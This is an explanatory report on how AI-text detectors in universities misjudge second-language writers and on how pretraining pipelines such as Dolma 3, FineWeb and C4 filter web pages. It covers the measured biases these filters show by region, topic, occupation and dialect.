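A flag on AI-edited writing is arguably not false, because a model did choose some of the words. Pangram separated edited abstracts from originals very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the older set. If a university bans generative AI outright, such a flag points to a real breach. A reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article asked why AI use should be more legitimate for second-language students than for anyone else, when universities admit them based on a language test. The reader argued that many come partly to improve their English and that a flag could prompt an offer of support. Universities also limited language help before chatbots existed. In the synonyms case, the finding of collusion stood because another person's input had gone beyond the university's proofreading policy.

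Flagging a student's AI-polished essay is arguably an error if the student did the work being assessed. A biology essay mainly tests biology, so a student who did the reading and analysis has done most of what the marker wants to assess. Sam Illingworth, a professor at Edinburgh Napier University, told Times Higher Education that using AI is legitimate for students whose first language is not English. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, argues that AI use by second-language writers is a question of learning, which a choice between "permitted" and "cheating" misses. Where the rules allow AI polishing, a misconduct charge based on the flag accuses a student who followed them.

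Karr and colleagues report figures separately for both readings. Both sides can accept that the detector has correctly identified a model's wording, so they disagree mostly about the university's rule. The score is little help to a university that permits AI editing but forbids AI authorship, because Pangram flags most texts of both kinds. A complete ban on AI would make the flag more informative, but would take language help away from the students who need it most. That tradeoff may be fair in a course that teaches English composition, but it is harder to defend in chemistry.

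Pangram also sells labels for lightly and moderately assisted text. These might separate polishing from ghostwriting, but Karr and colleagues did not test them.

### Who has switched detectors off, and who keeps them

The University of Waterloo in Canada removed Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. In *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, the university cited research on AI detectors' unreliability and their bias against students whose first language is not English. It also objected to the cost and said that in its own tests the product had more than once rated human writing as 100% AI.

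Curtin University in Australia disabled the same feature on all its campuses from 1 January 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) gives trust and clarity as the reasons and does not mention bias. Its staff guide says that nobody can reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work.

Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Davis objected to false positives and to the fact that only instructors can see Turnitin's AI report, so students cannot raise a problem before an instructor does. The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records a complaint about the cancellation itself, that the tool disappeared mid-semester with very little warning.

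Mashabane (2026) asked nine South African universities about AI detection for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* and found them divided. Cape Town and Stellenbosch dropped detection in late 2025, and the Free State announced that it would follow in July 2026. The University of the Witwatersrand never used it. North-West University keeps it as a first indicator, citing accuracy above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%. Johannesburg uses it selectively, and staff review the results.

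The University of Melbourne gives the fullest defence of the detector in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*. It argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free tools and wrongly assumes that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. It also says Turnitin took care to include second-language writers in its training data. The university quotes the company's 2023 figures, which show that the detector caught 84.2% of AI documents and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human ones. If one essay in ten is machine-written, those rates give an overall accuracy of about 98%, with about one flag in 14 wrong.

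Melbourne is right that results for free detectors do not apply to Turnitin, but it relies on Turnitin's own figures, which do not show the false-positive rate for non-native writers. It also warns staff that a regular or formulaic style may raise the risk of a false positive, and many second-language students write careful prose in that style.

Melbourne requires other evidence before staff can make an allegation. This protects students, but some of the evidence the university suggests is less independent than it looks. Staff may consider whether the language is unusual for the course or differs from the student's earlier work. A second-language student who has seen a tutor, or whose English has improved, could look suspicious on both counts. Fake references are better evidence, although the postgraduate in the OIA case blamed a mix-up over sources.

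Some universities are reconsidering Turnitin over concerns about AI training, which are unrelated to false flags. The University of Southampton is leaving because the company intends to revisit plans to train AI on student work, according to the university's *Turnitin* page. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports similar worries at University College London.

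### What the alternatives cost

The easiest precaution is not to score short texts. Melbourne advises staff to use the detector only on work of more than 300 words. Many detectors make more mistakes on short passages, so this should protect everyone a little, but it doesn't help students whose long reports are formulaic.

Raising the threshold for flagging text also takes little effort. Turnitin already withholds AI scores below 20%, accepting that it will miss some AI text. If a stricter setting cut false positive rates from 5% to 1% for non-native writers and from 1% to 0.2% for native writers, the ratio between them would stay at five to one, but far fewer people would face an accusation. A higher threshold would help less with edited text. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of edited recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%, and GPTZero's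 share barely changed.

Drafts and version histories are easy to collect and are direct evidence of how a student worked. Curtin recommends Grammarly's Authorship function, which records how a document was written. But a student who drafts in Chinese and translates will have a history that looks odd or reveals a tool the rules forbid. Asking only flagged students for drafts also comes close to making them prove their innocence, so it is fairer to ask the whole class in advance. The material helps only if the panel weighs it, and in two of the OIA's cases the universities had not shown that they did. Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's post, doubts that notes and documentation work at all.

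Oral questioning takes more staff time. Fifteen minutes each for 300 students is 75 hours, not counting marking. Questioning can show whether a student understands the work, which is often what the university most needs to know, but it can't show who polished the sentences. It also puts second-language students under pressure to explain themselves in spoken English, and an imprecise phrase can count against them, as it did in the synonyms case. The OIA advises universities to allow for the time since the student did the work and to ask how the student prepared it.

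Redesigning assessment costs the most, and a detector is cheap by comparison. College of the Canyons in California paid $47,000 in 2025 for plagiarism and AI detection together, according to Undark (2025). Aformeziem concedes that staged submissions, oral defences and in-person work all take more staff time per student, and that this is why universities under financial pressure turned to software.

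There would be a strong case for redesigning assessments even if detectors had no bias. England's higher education regulator and the sector body Advance HE drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, and concluded that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement (Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*). The University of New England in Australia has reorganised its assessment in response to this problem. It lets students use AI freely in tasks meant for learning and checks what they know in controlled settings, so it no longer needed Turnitin's AI indicator and switched it off in February 2026. Supervised work can still be unfair, because time limits are harder on people who read and write English slowly, though extra time or a dictionary would help.

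## How do pretraining pipelines decide which web pages to keep?

A pretraining pipeline puts web pages through a series of filters, and a page that fails any one of them never reaches the model. Commercial developers usually keep the details secret. One of the best-documented recent pipelines produced Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on those models, shows how many pages each step removed from an initial 252.6 billion, which Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2024. Out of every 1,000 pages, these were left:

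| Step | What the step removes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Addresses containing words on a banned list | 991 |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 587 |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 366 |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves | 241 |
| Line clean-up | Lines of numbers or stock phrases such as "read more", and pages with nothing left after that | 213 |
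| Language | Pages with an English score below 0.65 | 188 |
| Sentences | Pages with fewer than five sentences or many odd ones | 152 |
| Exact copies | All but one copy of a page | 51 |
| Near copies | All but the latest version of a page | 39 |
| Repeated passages | Long passages found elsewhere, and pages with nothing left after that | 38 |
| Topic and quality | The lowest-scoring pages in each topic, and some others | 12 at most |

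The last figure is a maximum because the final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, and that count seems to include repeats.

The rules on length and symbols alone removed more than 60% of the pages, before any step had assessed the writing. The language step removed only 2.4% of the original pages, but it runs late, when earlier rules have presumably already removed many pages in other languages. In the test by Mohri and colleagues, English identification on its own removed almost 72% of the tokens in a crawl.

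### The guesthouse page again

Two of Dolma 3's steps can remove a page without measuring how good its English is. The invented guesthouse page from Kerala, with its English score of 0.60, would fail the language step. Suppose the owner moves the Malayalam booking terms to a separate page, which raises the original page's English score to 0.80. It now passes the language step but may fail the next one, which counts a sentence as questionable if many of its words begin with a capital letter or if it matches certain patterns typical of junk text. Dolma 3 drops any page on which at least 20% of the sentences are questionable. If three of the guesthouse page's 14 sentences are mostly names of temples and bus stops, the share is 21% and Dolma 3 drops the page. With only two such sentences, the page would pass.

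Pipelines apply lists of banned words differently. Dolma 3 matches them against web addresses, including parts of longer words, so a list containing "sex" could block a harmless address containing "Essex". C4, the early corpus that Dodge and colleagues studied, matches them against the text of the page. Deas and colleagues report that C4 has 365 million documents with its list applied and 395 million without it, so the list removed about 8%. The list also lowered the frequency of every feature of African American Language that they measured.

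### Rules designed for ordinary prose

Rules about length, symbols and layout take little compute, but they filter pages by form. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues tested such rules by training small models on data filtered with and without them. C4's rule against lines without closing punctuation removed about 30% of tokens by itself, which the team considered too many for FineWeb, their 15-trillion-token corpus. FineWeb instead drops pages on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10% of tokens. It also drops pages on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. A page that is mostly a bus timetable would fail that rule in any variety of English.

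The team chose these cut-offs by comparing two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which it had found to be better training data. It looked for values that were more common in the worse version and set the cut-offs there. A cut-off chosen this way removes a type of page that is worse on average, along with any good pages that look like it.

Filtering rules can discard many good technical pages. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data behind Beam, the first model that the AI company Reflection released for anyone to download. Reflection checked the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam against a widely used set of rules, which would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each subject. The company had avoided this loss by first sorting pages by subject and writing separate rules for most subjects.

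### What happens to copies

Removing copies cuts the number of pages from 152 to 38 in every 1,000, but it reduces the amount of distinct text much less, because one copy stays. Dolma 3 keeps an arbitrary copy when the copies are identical and the most recently crawled one when they are nearly identical. If a booking site republishes the guesthouse's description with a new header, the booking site's version may be the one kept.

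Developers disagree about how thoroughly to remove duplicate pages. Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, first removed near copies across all 96 of their web snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining text was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They then removed near copies only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. FineWeb can therefore contain many copies of a page that stayed online unchanged for years, but perhaps only one of a page that was online for a few months.

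The guesthouse page has now passed every rule. What remains is the quality score, for which developers have used four main methods.

### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

*CCNet* (2019) introduced the best-known perplexity filter. According to Penedo and colleagues, the filter scores text with an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia and keeps only text with low perplexity. An n-gram model is a simple language model that predicts each word from the few words before it, based on how often those word sequences appear in its training text.

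The filter removes gibberish well, because random strings of words almost never occur in Wikipedia. But it also favours text that sounds like an encyclopaedia. Encyclopaedia articles rarely address the reader or mention the writer, so a well-written diary or a friendly letter is likely to be hard for the model to predict. Misspelt words, dialect grammar and the names of small places are likely to be hard to predict too. *QuRating* (2023), a paper on rating training data with language models, notes that perplexity filters also let in simple and repetitive text because it is easy to predict.

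### Resemblance to a reference corpus

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell a reference corpus from ordinary web pages. The reference corpus consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points from other users. The classifier gave each crawled page a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how much it resembled the reference corpus.

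OpenAI did not use a fixed threshold. Its paper on GPT-3 gives a rule that involves chance: draw a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, and keep the page if the number exceeds $1 - s$. A Pareto distribution produces mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. In the version that OpenAI used, which starts at 0, the chance of drawing a number above $x$ is $(1+x)^{-9}$. Putting $1 - s$ in place of $x$ gives

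$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

| Score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

The random selection keeps a few unusual pages that a fixed threshold would reject, but it still strongly favors pages with high scores. A page that scores 0.9 is about 137 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.1. If some harmless feature of a writer's English lowered a page's score from 0.6 to 0.5, the page's chance of being kept would fall by almost half.

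This filter gives higher scores to pages with any trait the reference texts share, not just quality. Reddit users chose the WebText pages because they found them worth sharing, so their interests affect which subjects score well. A page about a guesthouse in Kerala could be clear, accurate and useful to travellers but still score poorly because it doesn't resemble a book, a Wikipedia article or a popular link.

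### Resemblance to a chatbot's answers

DCLM, a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering web text, changed the reference corpus. Its classifier learned to recognise text resembling OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic examples for training AI assistants, and ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Dolma 3's classifier learned from both of these and from two collections of chatbot conversations, one of them a log of a million exchanges between the public and ChatGPT. The negative examples were ordinary web pages.

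Both classifiers use fastText, which classifies text mainly by the words and short phrases it contains. It cannot check whether an explanation is correct, but it can recognise phrases common in explanations, such as "this means that" or "for example", and will tend to favour pages that sound like a helpful answer.

Much of the reference text is machine-written, so this filter may give a higher quality score to a web page that reads like ChatGPT's prose. A student whose essay reads that way risks being accused of using AI if a detector flags it. Someone who writes plain, orderly English could therefore benefit from this kind of filter even if detectors put them at a disadvantage.

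Dolma 3 assigns each web page to one of 24 topics, ranks the pages within each topic by quality score, and discards the lowest 40% of each topic. The guesthouse page is therefore ranked against other travel pages and does not have to sound as explanatory as a chemistry lesson to be kept. However, on test pages, the topic classifier put about one in five travel pages under another topic, where they would be ranked against pages on that topic instead.

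A page's quality score affects both whether a model is trained on it and how many times. *Olmo 3* describes a curve that repeats higher-scoring pages more often, up to seven copies for the best group in a topic. The developers also chose how much of each topic to use, and greatly increased the share of science and software. A travel page can therefore pass the quality cut and still be left out because the mix needs little more text about travel.

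### Ratings by a language model

FineWeb-Edu uses a language model's ratings of pages instead of a reference corpus. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt uses an additive scale, so the model considers one criterion at a time and adds to the total. It also includes an instruction to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because the model might otherwise favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

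Rating 15 trillion tokens with a model as large as Llama would have cost too much, so the team trained a small model to imitate Llama's ratings. They ran it on all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number, and kept pages with 3 or more. On pages held back for testing, the small model achieved an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines how many of the right pages it found with how many of its choices were right. A page counted as right if Llama had also given it at least 3, so the score does not show whether teachers would agree.

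A filter like this tends to keep pages on school subjects. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education, history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on business, entertainment, travel and property. The guesthouse page would almost certainly score below 3, and so would an equally good page about a guesthouse in Cornwall.

Other ratings do assess the writing. *CuraWeb* (2026) uses a prompt with nine criteria, including knowledge, logic, safety and writing. A page gets 0 for writing if serious grammar or spelling errors make it unreadable, and only 1 if it is readable but has several errors that interrupt the reader. A learner's web page could lose marks under this rule even if everything on it were true and useful. *QuRating* tried asking a model which of two texts had "a more polished and beautiful writing style", but found while designing the prompt that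 "beautiful" favoured literary writing and "polished" academic writing.

### Different filters, different ideas of quality

Reflection's tests suggest that these scores do not mostly choose the same pages, as they would if they all measured the same underlying quality. The company compared the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers with one it had built for Beam. A rank correlation of 0 means that two rankings are unrelated, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

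| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages, labelled by Reflection's AI judge (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Difficult pages picked by hand (AUROC) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages by another AI judge (rank correlation) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Reflection trained its classifier on labels from the same judge that labelled the first test, so the classifier was almost certain to win that test. The hand-picked set was small and chosen to be difficult, and it included well-written pages on taboo subjects. The results are therefore weak evidence that Reflection's classifier is better in general, but stronger evidence that "quality" depends on who defines it, because DCLM's ranking of the 100 pages was almost unrelated to the ranking by Reflection's judge.

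The choice of threshold also matters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Olmo model, describes tests on the web pages that the developers had already used for pretraining. A low cut-off on the DCLM score kept about 65.6% of them. With FineWeb-Edu's scores, a cut-off of 2 kept 20.3% and a cut-off of 3 kept only 5.8%. Beam's classifier falls between these extremes, keeping 45% of the English web tokens that had passed the earlier rules. A score that slightly disfavours a group of writers does far more damage at a strict cut-off, where few pages are kept.

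### A detector and a filter judge the same writer

Perplexity filters discard text with high perplexity, while perplexity detectors flag text with low perplexity. Both can easily penalise the same writer, for different pieces of writing.

A hypothetical student from Vietnam is learning English and uses a fairly small vocabulary. She writes a long post about motorbike repair on a public forum and misspells one word in ten. She then writes an essay for her course in the same plain words, but corrects all the spelling.

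Suppose that her correctly spelt words average 8 bits of surprise under the filter's simple Wikipedia model, and 3 bits under the detector's more capable model. Suppose also that each misspelt word costs 10 extra bits under either. With one misspelling in ten words, the average surprise rises by 1 bit, so perplexity doubles:

| Text | Filter's perplexity (drops above 400) | Detector's perplexity (flags below 10) |
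|---|---|---|
| Forum post with misspellings | $2^9 = 512$, dropped | $2^4 = 16$, not flagged |
| Corrected essay | $2^8 = 256$, kept | $2^3 = 8$, flagged |

The numbers in the two columns are not comparable because they come from different models. Within each column, only the spelling changed. Correcting her spelling mistakes would have kept the filter from removing the forum post, but it led the detector to flag the essay. A small vocabulary and frequent misspellings, which cause these problems, often occur at the same stage of learning a language.

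The comparison holds only for tools that use perplexity. Dolma 3, FineWeb-Edu and Beam all score quality with trained classifiers, and many detectors use trained classifiers too. A classifier may penalise the student's forum post for its spelling or reward it for explaining something step by step, so a page's perplexity alone isn't enough to predict what such a filter will do.

A detector's mistake directly affects the writer, who at least has a chance to find out and object. When a pretraining filter wrongly removes a page, the writer isn't directly affected and will never find out. The effects appear only when the filter makes the same kind of mistake on millions of pages, which makes a whole way of writing rarer in the model's training data.

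### Detectors as data filters

A developer could also use an AI-text detector as a pretraining filter to keep machine-written pages out of the corpus. One reason is to avoid model collapse, the decline researchers have observed when they repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. The models' text becomes less varied with each round, and rare words and constructions are among the first to disappear.

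Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, proposed a remedy of this type. They trained a detector to estimate how likely it was that each training sample was machine-written, then used the estimates to decide how often to draw each sample. In tests on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the method prevented collapse, and it improved performance when the mixture contained enough human text. But they fine-tuned existing models on Wikipedia passages and machine-written continuations of them, so they did not test how the method would affect learners' writing in a crawl of the whole web.

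There is no good public evidence on whether large developers use AI-text detectors to filter pretraining data. None of the main filtering steps described for FineWeb, Dolma 3 or Beam's web data is an AI-text detector, but companies that keep their recipes secret might use one. Developers also have reasons not to remove machine-written text. Many add it on purpose, and DCLM-style quality scores are already based partly on machine-written examples of good writing.

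If developers did adopt detectors, the detectors' errors would affect the corpus, though small errors would matter less there than in a university. Suppose a detector wrongly removed 1% of native writers' pages and 5% of non-native writers' pages. Non-native writers' text would shrink by about 4% relative to native writers' text. A quality filter that kept 60% of one group's pages and 50% of the other's would have about four times that effect.

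A poor detector or an aggressive threshold could make the loss much larger. Processing billions of pages requires a fast detector, so Drayson and colleagues considered only models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Smirnov's ELECTRA detector was also small. If it were used as a filter at the setting that caught most text from unfamiliar generators, it would discard more than two-thirds of the human-written formal prose, whether the writers were native or non-native.

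## Whose English do the filters remove?

A filter can reject a page for its topic, the kind of page it is, or the form of its English, such as grammar and spelling. Bias against a way of writing English would show up as a penalty on form. But groups of writers also differ in what they write about and where they publish, so a filter that ignores form can still remove far more of one group's text than another's.

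### Websites from Asia

The closest evidence on English from outside the West comes from Lucy and colleagues. For each of 10.3 million websites, they used the "about" page to learn who ran the site and put another page, chosen at random, through ten filters. Four of the filters identify English, and five score a page by how closely it resembles a reference corpus. The tenth is a set of rules about length, repetition and common words that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model.

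The researchers labelled each site with the country its "about" page mentioned most often. When they checked 200 pages by hand, about 79% of the sites with a country label came from that country. Wrong labels mix the regions together, so the true differences between regions are probably somewhat larger than the measured ones.

The sample contained 3.0 million American sites, 335,000 Indian ones and 30,000 Nigerian ones, or about 112 Indian and 10 Nigerian sites for every 1,000 American ones. Dodge and colleagues found a much greater imbalance in C4, with 34 pages hosted in India and 0.3 in Nigeria for every 1,000 hosted in the United States. But this method counts a Nigerian business that rents space on an American server as American, so the C4 figures probably understate the amount of Nigerian text.

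Gopher's rules affected the regions fairly similarly, removing 26% of pages from Northern Europe and Northern America, 30% from Southern Asia and 31% from Eastern Asia.

The other nine filters score pages, so the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth. CLD2, a language classifier, gave so many pages the same score that it removed only the bottom 5.2%. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

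Subject matter explains part of that gap. To separate the two, Lucy and colleagues ran a regression for each scoring filter that held constant the site's topic, the page's length and whether an individual or an organisation ran the site. One term covered the continent, and another covered five "core" English-speaking countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Adding the two terms together shows how much higher a page from the United States or Canada would score than a similar page from Asia or Africa. The figures are in standard deviations of each filter's scores, and a minus sign means that the North American page scores lower:

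| Filter | Compared with Asia | Compared with Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Language classifier: fastText | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Language classifier: CLD2 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Language classifier: CLD3 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Language classifier: langdetect | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites | −0.03 | −0.06 |
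| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (GPT-3's method) | −0.06 | −0.06 |

All four language classifiers and the perplexity filter gave Asian pages lower scores. Three of the four classifiers trained on reference corpora slightly favoured Asian pages over North American ones. African pages lost very little under any filter. On this evidence, the regional penalty comes mainly from language identification and falls on Asia, not on the non-Western world in general.

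The penalty is also moderate. The gap of 0.19 on fastText is slightly smaller than the effect of halving a page's length (0.21). Small shifts can still decide whether a page near the cut-off is kept. The sample probably understates the problem, because it excluded any English page that fastText gave an English score of 0.5 or lower.

The perplexity filter and the Wikipedia classifier were both trained on Wikipedia, but they treated pages from Asia differently. Their rankings of 50 topics also matched only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.38), while the perplexity filter's ranking closely matched that of fastText, a language identifier (0.86). Foreign words and unfamiliar names raise perplexity, which may be why the perplexity filter's scores resemble those of a test for English.

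To find out why Asian pages scored lower for English, the researchers scored them paragraph by paragraph. Regions with lower scores had more paragraphs that the classifiers labeled as another language, with an average correlation of −0.79. Some of these paragraphs were English passages full of names, and others were in another language, such as Chinese on East Asian pages or Polish on East European ones. The researchers did not estimate how much each kind contributed to the lower scores.

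It also didn't test whether the grammar of Indian or Singaporean English lowers a score. The results show that classifiers miss English from parts of Asia, probably because of names and neighbouring languages, but not that they reject Asian varieties of English as such.

Two other results weaken the idea that filters generally favour rich, English-speaking countries. Lucy and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by the status of English there. The groups' scores overlapped considerably, although the researchers had expected higher scores for countries where English is the main language. They also found no reliable link between a country's scores and the size of its economy once they left out China, which has a very large economy and often received the lowest scores.

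### Topics and occupations

Topic usually had a larger effect than region. Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from legal sites. Many of the fashion and shopping pages were short and repetitive, and some were mostly product names, with the content in pictures. Travel sites, the guesthouse's category, were among the least affected, losing 22% of their pages.

The filters that score resemblance favoured the subjects of their reference corpora. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, the filter based on Reddit links kept 32% of pages from news and media sites. The Wikipedia filter kept 26% from research and university sites. The same pattern appeared in the occupations and other roles that people gave on their "about" pages. A filter with no preferences would show about 10% throughout this table:

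| Filter | Kept most often when only the top tenth survives | Removed most often when the bottom tenth goes |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit links | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Law clerks, 30% | Jewellery designers, 17% |
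| fastText English score | Christians, 32% | Lighting designers, 19% |

Filters may remove far more of a home inspector's text than a game developer's, even if the inspector writes standard American English. CLD2 also removed 9% of language teachers' pages and 8% of translators' pages, compared with 5.2% of all pages. People in those jobs have good reason to put two languages on one page.

More prestigious occupations did somewhat better under all five resemblance and perplexity filters, but the correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.23, and the prestige ratings came from Americans. Pay was significantly related to the results of only two filters, Gopher's rules and Wikipedia perplexity.

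The filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals'. The researchers had expected the reverse, because organisations can afford editors and individuals write more casually. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. GPT-3's method, keeping only the top tenth of pages, retained 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. Individuals usually scored higher even within the same topic, which is evidence against the idea that these filters simply remove informal English.

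### School newspapers

Websites rarely include their writers' schooling or wealth, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used school newspapers in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, because public records describe each school and the area around it. The researchers rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description and scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 from 1,410 American high schools.

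The researchers averaged the scores, which run from 0 to 1, for each school, then used a regression on 968 schools to estimate how the average changed with one characteristic while the others stayed the same:

| Difference between two schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| County population entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +0.069 |
| 10 percentage points more local adults with a degree | +0.006 |
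| Local homes worth twice as much | +0.010 |
| Twice as many students | +0.006 |
| Public instead of private | +0.015 |

Each effect is small, but they tend to occur together. One school might have 400 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another might have 1,600 students and be in a county that is 5% rural, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The regression predicts that the second school's newspaper will score about 0.12 higher.

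Under GPT-3's selection rule, an article scoring 0.37 is about 1.9 times as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.25.

The characteristics in the table explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and it is hard to tell which matters most. When the researchers added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, the effects of rural location and home values were no longer significant. When they instead added the racial make-up of each school, newspapers from schools with more Asian students scored higher, while the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect.

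The researchers also looked at the content of 10,000 opinion articles. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 0.35 higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 0.25 higher. Doubling an article's length added 0.09 to its score. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

The comparison between schools did not control for topic in this way. A newspaper in a wealthy suburb may score higher because its students write in a more formal style, or because it prints more about national politics. The study shows that GPT-3's filter gives higher scores to text from richer, more educated and more urban places, but not that the students' writing style is the reason.

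The preference for politics is unsurprising given the reference corpus. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the sites in an open copy of OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the two largest sources.

A high score did not mean that an article was accurate. The team scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between their scores (p = 0.085). One article containing disinformation about COVID-19 scored 0.98. Literary prizes did not predict the scores well either. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than a collection of self-published novels.

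### Exam essays by learners

Gururangan and colleagues also used the filter to score about 12,100 TOEFL essays by learners of English. Each essay was on one of eight questions and had an official mark for writing quality.

Better essays scored only slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12. The question made a far greater difference:

| Statement the candidates discussed | Average score |
|---|---|
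| Most advertisements make products seem much better than they are | 0.74 |
| There will be fewer cars in use in twenty years | 0.22 |
| Young people do not give enough time to their communities | 0.16 |
| It is best to travel in a group with a tour guide | 0.05 |

Under GPT-3's rule, an essay scoring 0.74 is about 50 times as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.05. Essays on the tour group question tend to describe personal experiences, which may partly explain their low scores, since the filter also tended to score school newspaper articles lower when they used "I".

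Proficiency also affected the score, but far less than the essay question did. With the question held constant, essays in the highest band of marks scored about 0.075 above those in the lowest. For an essay that would otherwise score 0.05, a gain of that size raises the chance of passing the filter by roughly 40%.

The test shows that the filter responds much more to what learners write about than to how well they write. It included no native writers, so it cannot show whether they would have scored higher on the same questions.

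### Banned words and harm filters

Filters for offensive material remove fewer pages than quality filters, but the best-known example removes them very unevenly. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its list of banned words. They used a classifier that had learned from 60 million tweets, matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity, to assign each document to the dialect it most resembled:

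| Dialect label | Documents the list removed | Share of C4 after removal |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2.0% |

Deas and colleagues later counted documents in both versions and got a similar result. The version without the list contained 447,032 documents whose most likely label was African American English, and the filtered version contained 280,604. That is a drop of 37%, compared with about 8% for documents overall.

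However, both teams used the same classifier, and it makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, to read documents it had labelled as that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 23% to 45% of the documents, depending on the classifier's confidence. Surprisingly, the share was lower when the confidence was higher.

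Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So 42% is the removal rate for documents that resemble African American tweets, and the rate for text actually written in the dialect could be higher or lower.

Dodge and colleagues compared 22 types of reference to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "lesbian", had the strongest association with removal by the list, though they give no removal rate for text about LGBTQ people. They then read a random sample of 50 removed documents. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those mentioning "gay". Most removals in that small sample were therefore the kind the list's users intended, but the list also removed pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

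The list was also imprecise in general. When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed documents by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

Later work has compared the list with other ways of reducing harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. The earliest models covered had no harm filter. Developers of a later group published their methods, but most recent reports describe filtering vaguely or not at all. According to the review, the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 are among those that do not mention a harm filter for pretraining data. Results for published filters may therefore be weak evidence about current commercial models.

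Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each. They identified the people whom each page named, looked up their gender and origin, and measured what share of the mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Four of the filters gave these results:

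| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the first Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
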